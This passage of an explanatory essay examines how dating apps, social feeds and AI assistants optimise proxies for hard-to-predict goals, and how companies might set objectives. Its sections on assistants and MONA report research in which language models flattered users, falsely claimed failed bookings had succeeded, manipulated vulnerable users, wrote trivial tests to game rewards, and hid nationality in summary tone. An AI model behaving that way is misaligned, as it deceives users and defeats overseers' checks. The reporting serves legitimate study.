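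The best recent evidence on attitudes comes from an experiment on X (formerly Twitter). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. They were, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect.

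One likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. This could help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

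A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small for an individual, but it could matter politically across millions of users. The experiment also found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility between supporters of different parties. This is evidence against the part of Russell's claim about extremism, but the experiment covered seven weeks on one platform, and such attitudes may take longer to change.

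Neither field experiment measured whether people's clicks became easier to predict. A change in average opinion does not show this, because a whole population can move to the right while its members remain as varied and changeable as before. The experiments also do not show whether X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because doing so changed users profitably or because those posts already attracted more clicks. There is therefore good evidence that a planning system can learn Russell's mechanism in simulation, but no direct evidence that the mechanism explains what real feeds have done.

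### Narrower behavior with other causes

Even if researchers found that people's choices had narrowed, they would still have to show that steering caused this. Greater similarity between people also does not show that any one person has become more predictable. A system that recommends the same popular song to everyone can make listeners more alike while each hears a wider range of music than before. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) discusses this pattern, in which individuals explore more but total demand concentrates on fewer items.

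Writing assistants can have a similar effect without being rewarded for it. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more similar to each other. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with an assistant set up to favor one side moved toward that side, both in their text and in a later survey of their opinions. Neither assistant learned from the participants' reactions, so these experiments show that AI suggestions can influence people, but not that a system learned to exploit that influence.

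## What dating apps, feeds and assistants were set to optimize

Researchers know what a simulation optimizes because they wrote the objective, but outsiders have to infer what a commercial product optimizes from company statements, leaked documents and, occasionally, published code. For dating apps, social media feeds and AI assistants, enough of this material exists to compare the target a company names with the quantity it ranks by or trains on. The two usually differ. The target may be too hard to predict or too slow to observe, or the proxy may make more money.

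### Tinder and the Spark

According to DatingNews (2026), Tinder's recommendation systems used to balance several objectives, including likes, retention and revenue. In July 2026 Tinder combined them into one system, which ranks profiles by the chance that two people will match and then reach a "Spark", a conversation that goes back and forth at least six times. Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's chief technology officer, said in September that Sparks were now "the only objective" of its machine-learning algorithms, although the new system did not yet cover all users.

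Tinder's stated target is connection, which need not be lasting. Match Group (2025) divided the market between its apps, giving Hinge "intentioned dating" and Tinder "casual connections", so lasting relationships are a fair test of Hinge but not of Tinder. But even a casual connection usually involves meeting, and a Spark can happen without a meeting.

Match Group's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) describe Sparks and Sparks Coverage (the share of users who reach one) as the "clearest signals of product efficacy and real connection". The evidence for this is Tinder's analysis of millions of its own messages. According to *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* (Umoh, 2026), the company found that conversations of six or more exchanges were more likely to develop into flirting and plans to meet.

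Some of that link is almost automatic. Arranging to meet takes several messages, so most couples who plan to meet will have passed the threshold, and a longer conversation has more room for flirting. People who like each other also write more. None of this shows that a ranking that produces more Sparks will produce more meetings.

Match Group may be able to check this. In 2025 its chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, said he was following the match rate, exchanges of contact details and "inferred IRL meetups", which are estimates of whether two users met in real life. Contact exchanges and inferred meetups are closer to the target than a Spark is. The company's remarks for the first two quarters of 2026 give figures for Sparks but not for meetups or couples who stayed together.

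The published figures compare each period with the same period a year earlier:

| Period in 2026 | Sparks | Sparks Coverage | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | −1% | +6% | not given |
| April to June | −4% | +2% | −4% |
| July | −1% | +5% | −2.5% |
| August | +2% | +6% | −1% |

Sparks are a total, so they fall when the app loses users. Sparks per daily user were flat for April to June, up about 1.5 percent for July and up about 3 percent for August. That fits the company's view that the new ranking works, but Sparks Coverage was already up 6 percent in March, four months before the new system arrived. Match Group's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) explain that the spring comparison was harder because Tinder had already begun to improve a year earlier. Tinder also introduced a new logo and design worldwide and expanded its in-person events around the same time. Only a randomized comparison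 of the two rankings could show how much of the rise came from the algorithm.

A ranking could also raise Sparks without improving connection if it favored criminals or people who enjoy chatting for its own sake. In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2025), Senators Margaret Hassan and Marsha Blackburn warned Rascoff that romance scammers, who build a relationship to extract money, get high rates of positive replies, which an algorithm may count as compatibility. They cited a 2012 study of data from a dating platform, in which some recommendation algorithms favored fraudulent users because those users always replied positively.

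The senators wrote ten months before Tinder switched to Sparks, but their concern applies more strongly to a ranking based only on sustained conversation. Scammers can easily reach six exchanges because their work is to keep victims talking. How much this matters depends on how many scammers get past the company's checks. On Hinge, a mandatory facial check for new users reduced contact with deceptive or harmful accounts by 20 to 30 percent in the countries that have it.

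The letter also recalls an old experiment at OkCupid, another Match Group service. Christian Rudder, who used to run OkCupid, reported that users sent more first messages when the site told them they were compatible, even if it had calculated that they were a bad match. A service can produce conversation by raising people's expectations. Match Group had already considered using messages as a sign of a good match by 2016, when it received a patent on a system that learns to predict relevant matches from the number and duration of messages between matched users. The patent does not show that the company ever used the method.

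### Hinge and the great date

Hinge names a target closer to what its users want. In 2025 Match Group described the app's single north star as "Getting Users on More Great Dates", and it described the same objective a year later. A few days after two people exchange phone numbers, Hinge's We Met feature asks each of them whether they went on a date and whether the other is the type of person they would like to see again. Hinge tells members that it takes a "no" into account when it recommends new people.

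It is less clear how much the We Met answers affect recommendations. In a longer explanation of its recommendation system, Hinge says the system learns from a member's stated preferences, their dealbreakers, and the people they have liked or matched with. The list does not include We Met. The explanation describes a system that forecasts matches by predicting "who you might like" and who is likely to like you in return. The feedback on dates may be a minor correction to that forecast.

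Hinge's reported results are mostly about matches as well. Match Group says that a new algorithm, launched in March 2025, increased matches and exchanges of contact details by 15 percent, "driving meaningfully more great dates". It gives no figure for the dates, although We Met is meant to count them. An exchange of phone numbers is better evidence than a match, since both people have to want to continue. But the extra exchanges may lead to great dates less often than the old ones did. If 1,000 exchanges used to produce 200 dates that people wanted to repeat, and the 150 extra exchanges succeed half as often, great dates would rise by 15, or 7.5 percent, which is half the increase in exchanges.

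Hinge's *Evolving Together* (2025) credits a "double-digit increase in matches" partly to better prediction of "mutual compatibility". Relying mostly on popularity can also raise the number of matches, so the increase doesn't show that the algorithm predicts compatibility. Questionnaires could not predict compatibility in the speed-dating studies, but Hinge has much more data than those researchers had, including every like a member has sent, so its algorithm may well predict some. It would help to know whether the algorithm shows two women of the same age in the same city the same men in the same order, as it would if it ranked men only by popularity.

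We Met has its own weaknesses as a measure. People who are busy with a new partner or have given up on the app may not answer. Hinge asks within days, when even a good pair may not have met yet, though members can answer later. The survey covers nothing beyond the wish for a second date. Deletion is another possible measure, since Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", but members may delete the app because they have found someone or because they are sick of it. Match Group has made it easier for people who deleted their accounts to come back, by restoring their old details. Their return would be useful evidence of how long their last relationship, if any, survived.

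Hinge is building its first model trained by reinforcement learning, which will decide when a member needs help and whether to send a nudge, a tip or something else. Match Group has described what the model will do but not its reward, which will shape what the model learns. If the reward is a reply within the hour, for example, the model will learn which nudges get replies in that time.

### Why dating apps count conversations

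The commercial explanation is that a dating app loses two customers when a couple leaves together. The senators wrote that Match Group's "business model is to keep users engaged", and some of the company's own statements support them. Match Group blamed Tinder's decline partly on "a focus on short-term monetization". Rascoff told Umoh that when he asked Tinder's employees what success looked like, many of those who had an answer, including designers and engineers, cited the quarterly profit targets promised to investors.

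In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Match.com had emailed non-paying members about messages from accounts it suspected of fraud, which members had to subscribe to read. Nearly 500,000 people subscribed within 24 hours of receiving such a notice. Match Group said that it had permanently ended the practice, and in 2025 it set aside $14 million for a settlement. If the allegation is right, the company sold access to messages that it had reason to think were harmful, and the difficulty of predicting relationships could not explain that.

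The switch to Sparks is harder to explain as an attempt to raise revenue, because it removed revenue as a factor in the ranking. Match Group estimates that tests and product changes meant to improve the user experience cost Tinder about $8 million in the second quarter of 2026, a little under 2 percent of the app's revenue. It expects them to cost $30 million to $40 million for the year and had been prepared for $60 million. These figures include many changes besides the ranking.

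The company says it believes that more Sparks lead to better retention and word of mouth, and so to more users. Hinge likewise calls word of mouth from "happy daters" vital to its success. Sparks are therefore a proxy for both connection for the user and growth for the business. The company has more reason to check growth, because it publishes quarterly figures on users and revenue.

Match Group had 13.3 million paying users in the second quarter of 2026, 6 percent fewer than a year before. Fortune (2026) reports that Match's competitor Bumble lost 16.4 percent of its paying users over the same period, that both companies were charging each remaining subscriber more, and that downloads of dating apps had fallen every year since 2019. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) notes that the industry's total revenue fell for the first time in 2025.

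Unpredictability cannot explain the timing of Tinder's change. Its ranking objective was different in August 2026 than in June, but relationships were just as hard to predict. The business had changed over the preceding years, as Tinder lost users that its old objectives were supposed to keep. The app can count everything in both the old and new objectives within days or weeks, and unpredictability, or more exactly the delay before a relationship's outcome is known, may explain why they share this feature.

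Noise is a weaker excuse for a company as large as Tinder. Suppose it randomly divided its 8.5 million paying users between two rankings and asked them a year later whether they were in a relationship with someone they had met on the app. If one in ten answered, each version would have 425,000 replies. By the usual sample-size formula, that is enough to detect a rise from 10 percent to about 10.2 percent. Tinder would still have to wait a year, and the ranking might affect who answers. Those obstacles are prohibitive for a routine test of a button, but a year is not very long for a decision about what the whole app should optimize.

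### Feeds that rank by engagement

Social media companies also say that they want to show people what is valuable to them, and more is public about how their systems work. In 2023 Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code. For each post, a model estimated the probability that the user would like it, reply to it and so on, and the ranking score was a weighted sum of these probabilities. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then responded to 75. A 2 percent chance of a reply thus added as much to the score as a 54 percent chance of a like. The engineers wrote that they first set the weights so that each term contributed about equally, then adjusted them from time to time to improve "platform metrics".

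In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues tested what such a ranking does for users. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected posts from the top of each user's algorithmic feed, along with posts that a chronological feed would have shown at the same moment. Participants weren't told which feed the posts came from. They rated the emotions in each post, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

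Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political posts. Sixty-two percent of the political posts it selected expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political posts also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new order may also have strengthened users' bias toward their own side.

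People in this study could say within seconds whether they wanted more posts of a certain kind, without anyone having to predict how their lives would go. The gap between engagement and stated preference on political posts is therefore better explained by the ease of collecting engagement data than by a low predictive ceiling. Platforms record billions of clicks and replies automatically, whereas a survey interrupts people and most of them ignore it. Commercial incentives also fit, since engagement is close to what advertisers pay for. But what people say they want is a proxy too. Whether a feed leaves someone better informed after a year is a much harder target, and its predictive ceiling may actually be low.

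In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, described how the company has tried to get past the shortage of answers. In 2012 it switched from favoring clicks to favoring watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. Later it began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued". Because few viewers answer, YouTube trains a model to predict the rating that everyone else would have given, which lets it use stated preferences in every ranking decision. But as in any sum of predictions, ratings that are hard to predict may carry less weight than the designers suppose.

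Facebook's record shows most clearly what a company does when its measure conflicts with other evidence. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", and it weighted comments and reshares heavily as signs of them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that changes to the feed had already reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. The *Wall Street Journal*, which obtained internal documents in 2021, reported that comments and original posts had been declining and that the company hoped to reverse this, so the drop in time spent does not establish that Facebook was giving up engagement for its users' sake.

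In the same documents, employees warned that the new weights rewarded outrage. In 2020 staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the model predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. According to an employee's account of a meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not want to launch it if it noticeably reduced the interactions metric. By then the company was protecting a metric it had introduced as a proxy for something else.

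Facebook did adopt another change. In September 2020 it cut the weight of an "angry" reaction, which had once been five times that of a like, to zero. The *Washington Post* later reported, also from internal documents, that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active. The earlier weight had brought the company no measurable benefit, so the commercial explanation fits this case poorly. Nor did choosing a better weight require predicting a distant outcome. A simple mistake about what anger signifies seems to have lasted about three years because the formula kept producing interactions.

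### Assistants that learn from approval

An AI assistant is usually meant to give answers that serve the person asking. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. Its answers praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

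OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a randomized test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tested for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the evaluation and user test results. OpenAI has since said that it should have listened to the testers and that problems of this kind can now block a release.

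Low predictability explains very little of this. Predicting whether advice to leave a job will turn out well is hard, but members of the public recognized the flattery within days. OpenAI had an easy way to measure the problem and had not built it into the decision.

There is also evidence of a commercial motive. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had chosen this version from several candidates because people who tried it were more likely to come back every day. It also reported that in October, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, the company's head of product called for a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year. These reports describe OpenAI's decisions and don't establish what the model had learned.

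In August 2025, between the two episodes, OpenAI published *What We're Optimizing ChatGPT For*. The company said it did not judge success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, and the flattering model had reportedly been good at producing them. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimize for time spent, but that promise does not cover the number of daily users.

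Even a single conversation with an assistant can win a user's approval without benefiting them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing a model by either ratings or willingness to return would have picked the sycophantic one.

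In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on such approval for longer. They simulated users who asked for emotional support, political opinions, help with bookings or advice on risky behavior, and then rated the conversation. They repeatedly trained a small language model toward the conversations with good ratings. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

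The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. An average over all conversations would hardly have changed, so an ordinary evaluation could have missed the problem. Adding safety training, or using another model to remove manipulative conversations from the data, sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Some real users are vulnerable too, and they have the same two buttons for rating conversations as everyone else. But in these experiments language models played the users and the researchers decided how users would rate the conversations, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often real users would reward it.

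### What would tell the explanations apart

If unpredictability or delay keeps a company from optimizing its target, we would expect the company to adopt a better long-term measure as soon as it has one, even when this costs money. A company that follows its commercial interest will adopt the measure only when doing so is profitable. The best-documented successes fit both explanations, because adopting the measure was profitable in those cases.

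Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang's *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015) describes how Google measured whether seeing search ads leads people to ignore them. Google showed random groups of users different numbers or qualities of ads for weeks, then showed all the groups the same ads. People who had previously seen more ads, or worse ones, clicked less on these. A short experiment would have recorded only the extra revenue from the extra ads. After estimating the long-term effect, Google halved the number of ads on mobile searches. Measures of user experience improved greatly, and the researchers expected revenue to end up higher as well.

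Spotify and its users also wanted the same thing over a longer horizon. Its 60-day listening target for podcasts increased long-term listening when the system learned from unfinished cases. The same was true of Hinge if Match Group is right that Hinge's algorithm improved dates, because more of its users also became subscribers. These examples are good evidence that a short horizon was the problem, but they cannot show what the company would have done if the longer view had favored the user and hurt the company.

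A dating company could produce that evidence. Suppose Tinder tested a ranking trained on meetups, or on answers like those to We Met, against its ranking by Sparks, and found after a year that the first produced more couples and fewer subscriptions. A company that had ranked by Sparks only because it lacked better information would then switch, so keeping the Sparks ranking would show that Tinder valued the conversations more than the couples.

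Records of what a company tried would be nearly as useful. If its engineers had trained a model on relationships and found that it could not rank profiles, the records would show the failed experiments. If the company never collected data on the target, even though it could have done so by asking former members, then low predictability was not the reason for leaving the target out, because nobody had tried to predict it. OpenAI has published enough about GPT-4o to place it in this second group, since no launch test had measured sycophancy. Tinder and Hinge have not reported the facts needed to classify them, which are whether they follow couples after the first date and whether those numbers have ever changed a launch.

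## How to specify an objective for an unpredictable outcome

A company that followed its couples for years would still have to decide what its learning system and engineers should pursue in the meantime. The options differ in what the company has to know, how long it has to wait and which mistakes it risks, and it can combine several of them.

### Judging policies by what happens to groups

The most direct option is to keep lasting relationships as the goal without predicting which pairs will last. The service randomly assigns members to two versions of the app and, years later, compares the share of each group who found a lasting relationship. As in the coaching example, this can work even if the best possible predictions are poor. The service needs many members and a way to reach people who have left the app.

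Testing a whole program of changes takes far fewer people than testing one small change. Detecting a single rise from 10 to 10.1 percent takes 1.4 million people on each version. Suppose the service makes twenty changes of that size in a year while a long-term holdout stays on the old version. If the effects add up, the share rises to 12 percent, which the service can detect with about 4,000 members in each group. The test can show that the changes helped overall, but not which ones helped.

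Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old version, and its users go without improvements. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies usually reserve holdouts for their most important changes. Yet long experiments can overturn an early result. When Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, they at first spent less time on the service, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. Statistical analysis of ordinary usage records is a poor substitute for such experiments. Researchers checked several of these statistical methods against a 21-month randomized experiment with ads on Pandora, a music service, and found that the methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

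Experiments on matching services have a further difficulty, because members of the two experimental groups compete for the same people. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested a ranking at Wantedly Visit, a Japanese service that recommends job candidates to recruiters. The ranking moved neglected candidates up recruiters' lists, in the hope that fewer candidates would leave. About 3,000 recruiters were randomly assigned to each version, but recruiters in both groups could see the same candidate. Only about 12,600 candidates appeared to just one group.

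In the main analysis, with about 20,000 candidates on each side, the odds of leaving within four weeks were 4 percent lower under the new ranking. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). If the true effect is that large, a test would need roughly 70,000 candidates on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A dating service could reduce the overlap by assigning whole cities to a version, but it would then be comparing perhaps a few dozen cities instead of millions of members.

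Judging by groups fails when nobody can measure the target even afterward. It also fails when the product changes so fast that, by the time the results arrive, they apply to a version of the app that is no longer in use.

### Letting later information correct the system

Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder, complained to VentureBeat that dating apps could follow people only as far as a match, although most matches never lead to a date (*Hinge now wants to know how your date went*). Hinge intended its We Met survey to find out what happened after the match.

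Suppose 10 percent of pairs who go on a first date form a lasting relationship. In 30 percent of pairs, both people later say they would like to meet again. A quarter of these pairs last, compared with under 4 percent of the rest. Those answers alone predict lasting relationships with an R² of about 0.11, but they come too late to affect the introduction. A service that expects to learn more should therefore keep its early decisions small and easy to reverse.

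Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platforms can keep more users by asking them what they want to see than by ranking on predicted engagement alone. Higher retention is only weak evidence, however, that users' lives improve.

The approach takes members' time, requires them to give up some privacy, and depends on frank answers. According to Hinge's *What is We Met*, matches never see each other's feedback, and the company uses it only to improve the algorithm and keep members safe. If members stopped believing this, many would answer politely or not at all. Later information is also useless if the service can no longer change any decision, or if nobody has checked how early answers relate to the final outcome.

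### Choosing an intermediate outcome that is worth having

A good first date is a pleasant evening even if nothing follows, so a dating service that openly adopts good first dates as its goal can justify its choices without proving that they lead to lasting relationships. A surrogate index, by contrast, is valuable only if it predicts the final outcome. If good first dates turn out to be poor predictors of lasting relationships, members will still have enjoyed them, whereas a service that maximized messages may have given its members nothing they wanted.

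The same reasoning applies to the agency that wants a child to be well in ten years. A child who is safe at home and attending school this year is better off this year, whatever happens later.

The drawback is that the service cannot use its figures for first dates to advertise lasting relationships. The two goals may also conflict, since a member who has a pleasant first date every Friday has less time for a third date with anyone. As in the theory of paying people for several tasks, whatever the service doesn't measure may get less attention.

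Even when an outcome is worth pursuing, people can game the way it is measured. Thomas and Uminsky describe how England's health service set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals canceled operations to free staff, kept patients outside in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, hospitals saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69 percent of patients said they had been seen that quickly. The dating service should therefore let members judge their dates instead of inferring success from its own logs. Asking members several questions would give a less noisy measure than asking one, as with the composite scales in the survey of 15-year-olds.

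### Optimizing less hard

A company can also keep an imperfect proxy and limit how strongly it selects on that proxy. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise way to do this, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of that distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes close to always taking the action with the highest expected utility.

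Suppose the service's staff have written 100 greetings for newly matched couples and normally pick one at random. The expected number of messages rises in equal steps from 1 for the worst greeting to 100 for the best. The best greeting falsely tells couples that they are a perfect match, which does unmeasured harm equivalent to losing 100 messages. The other greetings are harmless.

| Rule | Average messages | Average hidden harm | Messages minus harm |
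|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any greeting (q = 1) | 50.5 | 1 | 49.5 |
| Pick from the top half (q = 0.5) | 75.5 | 2 | 73.5 |
| Pick from the top tenth (q = 0.1) | 95.5 | 10 | 85.5 |
| Pick from the top two (q = 0.02) | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| Always pick the top greeting | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A q-quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy with this guarantee gets more expected utility. The service doesn't need to know which greeting is harmful, but it needs a fairly safe base distribution and some idea of how bad the harm could be. If the false greeting did ten times as much harm, picking from the top half would be the best of the five rules.

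MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If harm arises only from a particular combination of three independent choices, a 0.1-quantilizer can make that combination 1,000 times as likely (10 × 10 × 10). If each choice instead causes separate harm, the total expected harm can increase at most tenfold.

According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing gives the best guarantee when actions may have unlimited hidden harms but no hidden benefits. If hidden harm has a known limit, ordinary maximizing or imitation may be better. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitation keeps a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop the rare actions whose benefits offset the harms of other actions. The post leaves open whether many real tasks meet the conditions.

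When profiles are ranked by score, drawing from the top 10 percent instead of the top 1 percent reduces the expected gain by about a third under the normal model. This makes sense only when the score may differ from the best possible forecast in ways that strong selection would amplify.

Another way to limit a proxy is to cap it. Wantedly had ranked candidates by the chance that a recruiter would write to them and they would reply. Ute and colleagues found that candidates with very few matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches made little difference to candidates who already had several. So they aimed to minimize the number of people whose matches fell below a threshold, instead of maximizing total matches. The new ranking favored candidates with fewer than three recent messages from recruiters, provided a match was plausible. It favored them less the more often they already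 appeared near the top.

The cap removes the reward for giving a popular person a tenth match. It doesn't protect against a bad proxy below the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that the link they found between few messages and leaving may not be causal. In a comment on *When to use quantilization*, a reader considers a similar rule for teachers, who would get a bonus for reaching a certain test score and nothing extra for exceeding it. Good teachers who expect to reach that score would have little reason to teach to the test, but weak teachers would still have a reason to.

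### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

Reinforcement learning ordinarily gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later. This is how a system can discover long plans that raise its score in ways its designers neither intended nor understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to reward each step by

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

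MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The system learns nothing from a step's later consequences, so it can acquire far-sighted behavior only if the overseer understands why that behavior is useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and the program passed them, but not on how thorough the tests were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that bad programs could pass. Training with MONA on the same feedback led to a lower measured score but better programs, as judged by high-quality tests the model had not seen.

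In another experiment, a model summarized invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and skeptically for an English one. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

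The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used its success as the approval score, and the hidden signals returned. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks sensible before its results are known. This conflicts with learning from reports about how dates went. A service could use such reports to inform its overseers' general guidance once a year, but that would bring back some of the incentive, though more slowly.

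An experienced matchmaker could use this method to approve or reject the tips and reminders that an app sends. The method would discourage strategies that gradually change members' tastes, like those that planning systems learned in simulated news feeds. But it would not make relationships more predictable, since the matchmaker, too, can only judge by what is known at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't stop harmful behavior that earns reward in a single step, such as flattery. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. The researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

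### Stating principles of conduct

When someone asks an assistant whether to leave a job, the assistant cannot know how the decision will turn out, but it can be honest about the risks, ask about savings and avoid flattering the person. Some developers write such principles into a document, often called a constitution, and train the model to follow them. In a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which answers follow the principles better, and those judgments supply the reward.

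Marklund and colleagues distinguish consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, from deontological ones, which score actions directly. A big advantage of scoring actions is that a judge can do it immediately, however unpredictable the outcome. But it gives the system less help in finding good actions that nobody has thought of. For example, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, but can't write the steps down as rules.

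Principles also leave many choices open. "Do not mislead members about their compatibility" rules out the false greeting but does not determine whether Ana should meet Ben or Carl. "Act in members' long-term interest" only restates the target. And before a principle can be used to train a model, a judge has to score compliance with it. That score is a proxy that training can exploit, as with the rubrics for medical questions.

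Marklund and colleagues' argument about catastrophe can also apply to a system that uses a constitution. Their example is a coding agent whose reward, which could come from a constitution, scores the whole record of what happens after it acts. Under their conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make such an objective safe for a very capable agent. What the reward evaluates therefore matters more than how the principles are worded.

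### Declining to predict individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue for giving up prediction in many cases. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for pretrial detention, hiring and investigating families for child maltreatment.

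The critics found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight systems. The flaws are hard-to-predict outcomes, poor proxies, gaming, the gap between a good prediction and a good decision, training data that do not match the people the tool is used on, errors that fall unequally on different groups, and decisions that people cannot effectively contest. The critics conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise.

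The case for putting the burden on developers is strong, because their accuracy claims can be badly wrong. The health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63.

Their proposed alternatives include partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Institutions that use a lottery to allocate scarce college places or research grants openly admit that they can't tell which qualified applicant will do best. A partial lottery is also close to a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of applicants who qualify. Another alternative is to use simple categories. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American authorities gave vaccines first to groups such as healthcare workers and older people. The public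 could debate these priorities, and individuals could tell when their turn would come. The categories still relied on prediction, since age strongly predicts the risk of death, but nobody needed a personal risk score.

The main reply is that weak prediction can still beat current practice. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy decisions need only a forecast, as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only to know whether it will rain. They proposed using predicted mortality to decide who gets a new hip or knee, since a patient who dies within a year gains little from the operation. Replacing the riskiest 10 percent of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations. Wang and colleagues object that this change would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within a year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

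That ratio does not settle whether the change helps overall, because other patients would receive those operations. If they benefit as much as the people who have to wait, it does help. The critics' better objection is that Kleinberg and colleagues predicted death and did not measure who benefits from surgery. More generally, a tool's accuracy should be compared with that of whatever would replace it. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no legal expertise, and a formula with two inputs nearly equaled it. Those findings are a good reason to prefer the formula, but they don't show that a lottery would be better.

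In matchmaking, even weak prediction could help considerably. If 10 percent of pairs drawn by lottery from the eligible pool last, a score that correlates only 0.17 with the outcome could still be useful. Under the normal model, about 19 percent of pairs drawn from the top tenth by that score would last.

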